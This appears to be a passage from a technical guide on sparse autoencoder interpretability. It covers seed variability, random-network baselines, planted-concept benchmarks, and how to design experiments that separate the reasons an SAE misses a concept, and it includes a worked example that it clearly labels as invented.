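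If every architecture misses the concept, the model may still represent it. Almost all of these architectures describe an activation as a sum of a few learned parts, which may not suit the concept. They may also share limits on width or training data. A nonlinear probe, with the same controls as before, could still find the concept in the activations. If the probe fails too, the model more likely lacks the concept at that layer, but the failure doesn't prove it.

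## Checks with random seeds, random networks and planted concepts

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, and changing only the random seed can produce a noticeably different dictionary. Any difference between two SAEs may therefore be due to chance. For example, a latent that disappears when researchers widen an SAE or change its training text might also have disappeared with a new seed alone.

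### How much the seed matters

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Ghosh and colleagues later applied this strict rule across data budgets.

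Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1). The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and an unrelated description. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

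Variation between seeds matters for every data ablation. Suppose a concept gets a latent in half of all training runs, whatever the corpus. With one SAE per corpus, there is a 25% chance that the first has the latent and the second doesn't. A researcher who tracked 100 such concepts would see about 25 of them "lost" to a change that had no effect. With three seeds per corpus, a latent that appears in all three SAEs on one corpus and none on the other is better evidence. If exactly three of the six SAEs have the latent and the corpus makes no difference, all three will come from that corpus one time in 20. With five seeds per corpus, the chance of the equivalent split is one in 252. The seeds should also vary the order of the data, because changing the corpus changes that too.

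When researchers have labels for the concept, they can search each SAE separately for its best latent and compare the scores on held-out inputs, instead of matching vectors. A concept may have a good latent in both SAEs even if the similarity between the two dictionary vectors is below the 0.7 threshold.

Shared starting weights can hide how much latents depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all the SAEs in that collection started from the same seed, so similarities between them may overstate how reproducible their latents are. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) similarly attributes the reported stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared initialisation. The paper's method forces each latent's encoder weights and dictionary vector to have an inner product of 1, which made dictionaries more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated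 dead latents.

### Different latents in the same subspace

A second SAE may still capture a latent's information even if the latent doesn't reappear in it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own vector. Under this rule, which is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

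| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

More training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. Data ablations usually target rare concepts, so the latents of most interest may also be the least reproducible.

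Gerasimov and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within the same subspace. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 concepts. Eighty had random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right plane.

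In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also fitted those of other SAEs well. But some overlap is inevitable, because this subspace is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the available 768, or at least 450. A random subspace of that size would contain about 59% of a random vector's squared length. The researchers also say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

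If this explanation applies to a missing concept, a probe on the second SAE's reconstruction should still detect the concept, and a probe on a few latents should do better than the best single latent. In that case, changing the seed rearranged the concept across the latents rather than removing it.

### Comparing what matched latents do

Two latents can have similar dictionary vectors but activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared their effects on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Doing the same with the matching latent from another seed gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

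$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of held-out images.

The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP. At layer 11 of DINOv2, it was 70% with a narrower SAE and 41% with one twice as wide, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider SAEs are less reproducible. Almost no pairs passed when Li matched latents to SAEs with random dictionary vectors or SAEs trained on random noise, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners.

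The study also shows how lenient the usual threshold is. Li derived the same error for the vectors that the two latents add at the layer itself:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the dictionary vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of those values. The best possible $r$ gives an error of $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which is below 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with $c = 0.7$ have an error of at least 0.51, even if they activate on the same inputs. In practice, 59 to 89% of the pairs whose encoder and dictionary similarities both exceeded 0.7 passed, and no other pairs did.

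Combining several latents from the second SAE rarely helped. Li fitted a weight for every latent in the second SAE to imitate one latent in the first. For latents without a close match, at most 11 of these combinations passed in any setting. This result is compatible with the two SAEs sharing subspaces. Suppose one SAE has latents along the two axes of a plane, and another has latents along axes rotated by 37°. The only weights that remove everything along the first original axis also remove everything along the second. The second SAE can therefore reconstruct the whole plane, even though no weighting of its latents removes just one of the concepts.

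### Noise in the scores

Scores can vary even when the SAE stays the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. Two results for the accuracy of the best single latent over five datasets had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. A version with 113 datasets reduced this threshold to 0.004. Someone studying a single concept usually has one dataset, so the noise could well be larger.

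Chanin then trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On SAEBench's original single-latent probing test, a different variant scored best with each seed. So a sweep with one run per setting could yield a "best" width or L0 that another seed would not reproduce.

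One kind of latent-zeroing test was among the least reliable tests. With 50 latents zeroed, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was 23% of the average score. With 500 zeroed, scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Leask and colleagues used this kind of test to find that wider SAEs isolate concepts less well, so their finding needs to be confirmed with several seeds.

### SAEs trained on random networks

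Researchers often take a latent with a clear description as evidence that the model has learned the concept described. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated its latent.

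In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The random networks did worse at smaller sizes such as 70 million parameters. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has sparse structure. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of concept strengths, multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

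$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The same sparse concepts remain, but along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

Latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

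Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial reply. They found that few latents reappeared across seeds in a randomly initialised GPT-2, whereas the trained GPT-2 had many stable latents over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the two networks, which descriptions of the latents might not have done. The result is slightly surprising, because if the random network only preserved the directions of its input tokens, those directions should have reappeared across seeds.

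But a stable latent can still be wrong. If mixing two concepts gives a lower loss than learning a separate latent for each, as it does when L0 is too low, every seed may learn the same mixture.

Karvonen and colleagues, as cited by Heap and colleagues, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that board games differ from language, where individual words are sparse and already carry meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the same way.

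The activity of an interpretable latent follows some pattern in the input. To conclude that the model learned the concept, researchers should check that an SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights has no equally good latent. That SAE probably will have one for a concept such as a particular word.

### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained model but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One had a frozen random dictionary, another had frozen random encoder weights, and the "soft-frozen" version had to keep each dictionary vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

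The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, with 160 active at a time. The probing columns give accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe, best latent | Probe, best five | Editing |
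|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents scored almost as well for the soft-frozen version (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. They use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Trained SAEs had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, which covered several models and layers. They were also significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. Each group had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as trained SAEs.

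The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that point. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this version can learn a great deal. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity to such a concept from 0.6 to 0.31. With the tighter limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

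The fully frozen versions are stronger evidence. With a random dictionary, the best single latent kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. The encoder could still learn when to activate each latent, even though the vector that latent added to the reconstruction was random. With a random encoder, researchers choose the best of 73,728 random projections of an activation that already contains the concept, and some of these projections will track the concept fairly well.

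These baselines can also help identify when an SAE lacks a latent for a concept. If a trained SAE's best latent for a concept scores 0.70 and the frozen-encoder version's best latent scores 0.69, the trained SAE has no convincing latent for that concept, even though 0.70 is well above chance.

### Planted concepts

Researchers don't know the full list of concepts in a real model, but they can avoid this problem by creating artificial activations from directions they choose themselves. If another method recovers one of these planted concepts from the same data and an SAE doesn't, the SAE is at fault. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used this approach to compare dictionaries and encoders.

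Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 concepts as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average L0. In the first test, all concepts were equally common. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

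The TopK result shows that the concepts were learnable from these data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK differs only in applying the limit across a batch, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the two designs nearly indistinguishable on GPT-2, so the large gap between them here may depend on details of this setup. The toy space is also very crowded. If directions are random, the interference in reading one concept has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, compared with 0.26 for 160 active concepts in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

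In the second test, concept frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common.

The chosen frequencies show how little the missing concepts affect reconstruction. The most common 43% of concepts carry about 99% of the variance. If those are the ones TopK recovered, the 57% it missed account for only about 1% of the variance, so most of its 29% error has another cause. For the other three SAEs, the most common 9% of concepts carry about 59% of the variance, less than the 71% that these SAEs explained. The difference must come from latents that help with reconstruction without matching any single concept.

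#### Larger and more realistic tests

Independent concepts are unrealistic, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added correlations and hierarchies to their benchmark, SynthSAEBench. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the concepts belong to trees in which a concept can occur only with its parent, as "dog" requires "animal". The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts.

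The benchmark reproduces several findings from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and probes on SAE latents perform poorly. This makes it more plausible that the benchmark captures something about real SAEs. But the ranking of designs is not stable, even within the benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran it with their own training settings, Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity to the true directions (0.31 with 20 active latents), compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.64 for TopK.

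Chanin used the same artificial data to check the tests. Some tasks use concepts too rare for an SAE of that width to learn, which provides known examples of missing latents. If a search finds a good latent for one of these concepts, the search is too lenient. Other tasks combine planted concepts, since a human label such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate concepts for its capital and lowercase forms.

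#### Formal languages and board games

Formal languages offer a compromise, because researchers know the variables exactly but the model learns its own representation of them. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. Over 99% of the models' outputs were valid, so the models must have kept track of the relevant grammar in some form. The SAEs had latents for bracket depth, parts of speech and whether an expression needed exactly one more part.

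The SAEs' success depended heavily on their settings. On arithmetic expressions, TopK SAEs without normalisation preserved valid output 99.9% of the time, averaged over several widths and values of $k$. Normalising both the input and the reconstruction reduced this to zero. The model was the same in both cases, so a researcher who tried only the normalised SAEs might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't track the grammar.

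The interpretable latents also failed a causal test. Setting the "one more part" latent to a high, zero or negative value did not change how many parts the model generated. Evidently, either the model represented enough of the count elsewhere, or the latent followed the count without influencing it.

Board games offer similar control because the moves determine the position exactly. But a property can be true of the board without the model representing it in an accessible form. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess model, for example, some strategy concepts were hard to probe for.

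#### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when every concept has its own direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable if the artificial data are easier in every respect, but they may not be. Random directions can overlap in ways that a trained model would avoid, and a crowded toy space can be harder than a real one. An SAE that passes the benchmark may also still fail on a real model, because real activations also contain circles, dense structure and concepts nobody has listed.

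Korznikov and colleagues note that TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. They conclude that its success was an artefact of the toy data. But this conclusion rests on the same metrics they had just shown to be poor measures of whether an SAE finds true concepts, so the scores can't show whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's concepts.

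Planted data can show that a kind of failure is possible and which settings make it worse, but not how often it happens in a real model. Researchers could get closer to that rate by adding a known vector to real activations on randomly chosen tokens, then training SAEs with several seeds. The background would then have the real model's correlations and dense structure. By varying the vector's strength and frequency, they could find how strong and frequent it must be before a latent for it usually appears. If SAEs reliably find a planted vector as strong and as rare as the missing concept appears to be, rarity alone is unlikely to explain the missing latent.

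## Designing a study that separates the sources

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for the concept "purple underparts" in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper's explanation is that too few photographs contained the attribute for the SAE to learn a latent for it. That may be right, but the search would also have failed if the studied model didn't represent purple underparts, if the SAE was too small, or if several latents shared the concept. To support one of these explanations, researchers need tests whose results could have favoured the others.

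### Stating the claim

A testable claim specifies the model, layer, token position, concept and supposed fault. An example is "At layer 12, on the last token of a date, the activations contain this concept as a sparse direction, and the SAE lacks a latent for it because its training text had too few examples." The competing explanations are that the activations lack the concept, that they contain it in another form, that the SAE spreads it over several latents, and that the SAE's width, L0, optimisation, encoder or architecture is at fault.

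Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as an SAE having a latent for a concept, such as an $F_1$ score of at least 0.7 on held-out inputs. The score depends on how common the concept is in the test set. A latent that activates on 90% of positive examples and 1% of negative ones has an $F_1$ of 0.94 if the two classes are equally large, but 0.15 if only one input in 1,000 is positive. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap with a rule that a language model wrote to describe a latent for words starting with B. The rule scored 0.93 on a sample with fixed group sizes and 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A balanced test set is fine for comparing SAEs, but researchers should also report the precision at the concept's natural frequency.

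### The order of tests

The cheapest tests need no new SAE, and they can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Test | What researchers must train | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations | A linear probe and its baselines | If the probe fails, try other layers, tokens and nonlinear probes before blaming the SAE |
| Probe the reconstruction, the error and small groups of latents | A few small probes | If a few latents together detect the concept, look for splitting |
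| Replace the SAE encoder with a solver | Nothing | If an existing latent now detects the concept, the encoder was at fault |
| Sweep width and L0 | Several SAEs | If a latent appears, check it with new seeds |
| Change the SAE's training data | Several SAEs on new activations | If a latent appears, test it on text of a different kind |
| Change the architecture | Several SAEs, each tuned separately | If a latent or block appears, give the old design the same number of directions |
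| Retrain the studied model | Several pairs of models, and SAEs for each | Compare probes and latents between the two versions |

Searching for the best latent doesn't test the dictionary. Chanin shuffled the dictionary vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. The accuracy of probes on five latents only changed from 0.858 to 0.857, because these probes depend only on when the latents activate. Applying the unchanged original probe to the reconstruction does test the dictionary, so the second row includes both tests.

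The encoder swap is most promising when the relevant dictionary vector overlaps strongly with others. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* notes that theory guarantees recovery of a sparse code in one pass only if the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors is small. Researchers can compute these similarities in seconds, before setting up a solver.

The order reflects cost and not strength of evidence, since a reliable latent from a later test outweighs a failed linear probe.

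### Why changing one factor at a time can mislead

Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million, and an SAE with 16,000 latents has no latent for it. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet tended to learn a concept if it appeared more often than about once per $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of live latents. If the same rule holds here, widening the SAE to 131,000 latents won't be enough, because the concept is still too rare. Raising the concept's frequency to one token in 50,000 won't be enough for the narrow SAE either. Making both changes together would produce a latent, but a researcher who tries each one separately will conclude that neither width nor data matters.

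This is an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Let $y_{wd}$ be the average score, where $w$ is 1 for the wide SAE and $d$ is 1 for the data with more examples. The interaction is

$$I = (y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00}),$$

the effect of the extra examples in the wide SAE minus their effect in the narrow one. Estimating it takes all four combinations.

Width and L0 interact in real SAEs. At each layer of Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the reconstruction loss as a linear function of $\log n$, $\log k$ and the product of the two. The product is the interaction. If its coefficient is $\gamma$ and the coefficient of $\log n$ is $\beta$, the slope of the loss against width on log-log axes is $\beta + \gamma \log k$. When $\gamma$ is negative, extra latents therefore help more at a higher L0. With the numbers from the GPT-4 scaling law,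 making an SAE eight times wider removes 29% of the reducible error at $k = 32$ and 37% at $k = 128$.

Interactions can be much larger for individual concepts. Zhang and colleagues measured absorption of first letters in 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was 22 to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, it was at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs of every width. So varying width only at a high L0 would suggest that wide SAEs absorb very little.

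Architecture and width can also interact. In the concept annotation study, JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 latents matched human concepts barely better than untrained SAEs, but with 512 or more latents they came close to the other architectures. Comparing architectures at one small width would have ranked JumpReLU unfairly low.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers train SAEs for every combination of the factors. Here are the levels for one missing concept:

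| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Studied model | Concept in its training data; concept replaced |
| SAE's training data | Concept at its natural frequency; concept made more common |
| Width | 16k; 131k |
| L0 | 32; 128 |
| Seed | Five per combination |

This comes to 80 SAEs, or 40 if the studied model is fixed, and most studies should start with the 40. Adding levels quickly increases the number of SAEs to train. The vision sweep by Olson and colleagues covered 189 combinations of three studied models, three SAE architectures, three widths and seven sparsity settings, without varying the seed. All the SAEs were trained on ImageNet, which the main classification tests also used, so the sweep can't show whether the SAE's training data limited which concepts it learned.

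If researchers retrain the studied model, extra SAE seeds can't replace extra pairs of models, because they don't show how much the model itself varies between training runs. The refusal experiment on Qwen, which crossed two models with two corpora, didn't measure variation between SAE seeds or between training runs of the model.

The study should also track control concepts whose frequency stays the same. If their scores also rise, the new data improved the SAE generally, and the target concept's gain may have little to do with the extra examples.

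#### What to match

Every other difference between the SAEs is a possible explanation of the result. These are the ones that most often cause trouble:

- Tokens seen and distinct activations. Replacing passages keeps the corpus the same size, whereas deleting them shrinks it. Wide SAEs need more training, about 3.5 times as many tokens for eight times the width by the rule for GPT-2 small. Giving every SAE the budget that the widest one needs is the simplest solution.
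- Optimisation steps. The batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule should be the same for both corpora.
- Realised L0. Researchers should measure it on one common set of held-out text, because it changes with the text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, an SAE fine-tuned on UN debates had an L0 of 50 on the debates and 81 on general text. The L0 in a public SAE's name is only approximate as well. Delisle and Tan measured 118 for a Gemma Scope SAE labelled 107.
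- Learning rate. The best rate depends on width, so each width needs its own search, with the same number of trials.
- Token filtering. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations with a large norm, at a threshold that Delisle and Tan could not find specified.

If L0 stays at 32 while the width grows eightfold, the share of latents active at once falls by a factor of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest considering this share alongside L0 when comparing dictionaries, but a study can't hold both constant while changing the width. With enough L0 levels, the same grid allows one comparison at equal L0 and another at nearly equal active share. For example, a 16k SAE at an L0 of 32 can be compared with a 131k SAE at an L0 of 32 and then with one at an L0 of 256.

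*Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a grid. Its SAEs for Pythia-160M cover three widths and three levels of L0. For each combination, the paper lists the L0 achieved, the reconstruction, the agreement between seeds, and the numbers of dead and duplicated dictionary vectors.

### Comparing an effect with seed variance

With $S$ seeds per condition, the difference between two average scores is unlikely to be chance (at the usual 5% level) if it exceeds

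$$\Delta^* = t\, s\, \sqrt{2/S}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between SAEs that differ only in their seed, and $t$ is the critical value of the t-distribution with $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. This gives $2.27s$ for three seeds and $1.46s$ for five. Chanin derives the same formula but reports rounded values of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which are too low.

Chanin's $s$ came from evaluating one SAE repeatedly. A study of training must use the spread between training runs, which can be much larger. In Chanin's comparison of Matryoshka SAEs, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance in SAEBench's original single-latent probing score, the seed for 71%, and fluctuations during training for the rest. On the version of the score with 113 datasets, the variant accounted for 27% and the seed for 8%.

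An effect of size $\Delta^*$ would still go undetected about half the time, so researchers should plan for a threshold well below the smallest effect that matters to them. The formula also assumes the scores are roughly normally distributed. If an SAE either has a clear latent or has none, the scores fall into two groups, and counting how many seeds produced the latent is better.

#### Choosing an SAE without favouring it

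Suppose nine combinations of width and L0 are equally good and $s$ is 0.05. The best of nine scores will be about 0.07 above the true average by luck. If a researcher tries nine settings on the new corpus and only one on the old corpus, the new corpus will seem better even if the data made no difference.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using three separate sets of labelled inputs: one to choose the latent and its threshold, another to choose the width, L0 and learning rate, and a third only for the final score. But a held-out set doesn't correct for luck in the training run. One SAE may really have a good latent for the concept while most SAEs with the same settings don't. To make a claim about the settings, researchers should choose them first, then train SAEs with new seeds and report the average score. Zhang and colleagues report the best seed for each setting in several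 experiments. They say averages gave similar results on their real data, but on artificial data the seed could substantially affect the score.

The concept annotation study subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, to correct for wide SAEs having more latents to choose from. This baseline can be high. In one of Chanin's tests, probes on five latents reached an accuracy of 0.88 with a trained SAE and 0.75 with a random encoder at the same L0.

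*Beyond SAEs* gives another reason not to choose the winner by reconstruction, because an SAE that reconstructs better can learn a dictionary that varies more between seeds. In one part of the paper's grid, with an L0 of about 32, an SAE with a matching pursuit encoder explained 96% of the variance, while a ReLU SAE explained 84%. But the average similarity between matched dictionary vectors from different seeds was 0.51 for the matching pursuit SAE and 0.82 for the ReLU SAE.

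If the study compares rare and common concepts, it should also define "rare" without using the test set. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this with a separate sample of 500,000 artificial activations, which it uses only to rank concepts by frequency.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers study how a language model represents French Republican calendar dates, such as "9 Thermidor, Year II". They take activations from layer 12 at the final numeral. A 16k SAE with an L0 of 32 has no latent for these dates. About one token in a million in its training text is the final numeral of such a date.

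The negative examples include ordinary dates in texts about the French Revolution, numerals in kings' names, and lobster Thermidor. A linear probe on the activations has an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for a classifier that uses only the token. The same probe, without retraining, scores 0.64 on the SAE's reconstruction and 0.95 on the reconstruction error. The best latent has an $F_1$ of 0.21, and the best 16 latents together reach 0.33. Replacing the encoder with a solver raises the best latent's $F_1$ only to 0.23. So the activations contain the concept, the SAE drops most of it, and the encoder isn't the main problem.

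Next, the researchers prepare two corpora of a billion tokens with the same passages about the period. In the enriched corpus, one token in 50,000 ends a Republican date. In the ordinary corpus, the researchers write most of these dates in the modern form, such as "27 July 1794", so that Republican dates keep their original frequency of one in a million. They train five SAEs for each combination of corpus, width and L0.

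| Corpus | Width | L0 | Best latent, mean $F_1$ | SAEs with a latent | Probe on reconstruction, AUROC | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16k | 32 | 0.21 | 0 of 5 | 0.64 | The SAE drops the concept |
| Ordinary | 16k | 128 | 0.24 | 0 of 5 | 0.68 | A higher L0 alone doesn't help |
| Ordinary | 131k | 32 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 | 0.70 | More width alone doesn't help |
| Ordinary | 131k | 128 | 0.28 | 0 of 5 | 0.73 | Nor do both together |
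| Enriched | 16k | 32 | 0.26 | 0 of 5 | 0.83 | Other latents absorb part of the concept's direction |
| Enriched | 16k | 128 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.86 | The same, at a higher L0 |
| Enriched | 131k | 32 | 0.81 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 | The concept has a latent |
| Enriched | 131k | 128 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 | It has one at this L0 too |

The standard deviation between seeds is 0.06, so differences below about 0.09 could be due to chance. Untrained SAEs score 0.19 at a width of 16k and 0.24 at 131k, and this 0.05 increase accounts for most of the apparent benefit of width on the ordinary corpus.

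Relative to the first row, changing L0 adds 0.03, changing the data adds 0.05 and changing the width adds 0.06. None of these effects is reliable. But at an L0 of 32, the extra examples add 0.54 in the wide SAE, so the interaction is $0.54 - 0.05 = 0.49$. The threshold for an interaction is higher, about 0.12, because four averages contribute noise, but 0.49 is far above it.

The best-supported conclusion is that the original SAE was trained on too few examples of the concept and had too few latents to learn it even with more examples. The new latents might still respond to something that accompanies the dates, such as old legal documents, so the researchers test them on auction catalogues and museum labels, where the average $F_1$ is 0.77. They don't need to retrain the studied model, because the latents already show that its activations contain the concept.

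The study could also train an SAE with somewhat more than a million live latents on the ordinary corpus. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, this SAE should learn the dates. If it does, "too little data" and "too few latents" describe the same shortage, and either more data or more latents will fix it. If it doesn't, an SAE may need a minimum number of examples regardless of its width.

#### A real counterpart

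Zhang and colleagues carried out part of this design on DINOv3, an image model. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on images from ten classes, and then on the same data without tench, a kind of fish. They varied width and L0 in both cases and included the tench images when they searched for latents.

| SAE | Tench $F_1$, trained with tench | Tench $F_1$, trained without tench |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
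| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The other nine classes serve as control concepts. Their error rates changed by between −0.009 and +0.012, so removing tench mainly worsened the results for tench. A linear classifier on the activations had an $F_1$ of about 0.998, although it was tested on the images it was trained on. The model was the same throughout, so the lower scores come from the SAE's training data.

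With tench in the training data, a single TopK latent reached an $F_1$ of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of latents learned from other classes reached 0.80, so the drop in $F_1$ probably understates the loss of a dedicated latent. For ReLU, the combination had a precision of 0.94 but found only 61% of the tench. A concept absent from an SAE's training data can therefore still be fairly easy to detect from the SAE's code.

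The experiment has some limits as evidence about rare concepts. Deleting one class of ten also shrinks the training set by about a tenth. Tench was the easiest class to separate linearly, so others might behave differently. The experiment compares training on all of the tench images with training on none, so it doesn't show how many an SAE needs.

### From results to causes

The table lists the explanation that each pattern supports best and the rival explanation that would still need a test. The entries apply to patterns that hold across seeds, unless noted otherwise.

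| Pattern | Best-supported cause | Remaining rival |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes fail at every layer and token tried, the model fails behavioural tests, and no SAE has a latent | The model lacks the concept | The model represents it in a form that none of the methods can read |
| No single latent works, but a small group does | Splitting or composed latents | The concept occupies several dimensions |
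| A latent works with a solver's codes but not with the encoder's | The SAE encoder | The solver uses the latent to reconstruct a related concept |
| A latent appears as width grows, with the same data | Too few latents | The wide SAE also had more training |
| A latent appears only at a higher L0 | Too strict a sparsity limit | The latent mixes the concept with correlated ones |
| A latent appears with more examples, at the same width | The SAE's training data | The latent represents something that accompanies the concept in the new data |
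| A latent appears only with more examples and more width | A concept too rare for the SAE's size | The wide SAE trained better on the new data for another reason |
| A latent appears in some seeds under every condition | Unstable optimisation | A real effect too small for the number of seeds |
| A latent or block appears only with another architecture | A design that doesn't suit the concept's geometry | The new design had better tuning or more directions |
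| Latents and probes work only on the model trained with the concept | The studied model's training data | The model learned a related concept from the same passages |
| The probe works, but no SAE ever has a matching latent or group | Dense or curved structure | The concept is still too rare, or every SAE shares a fault |

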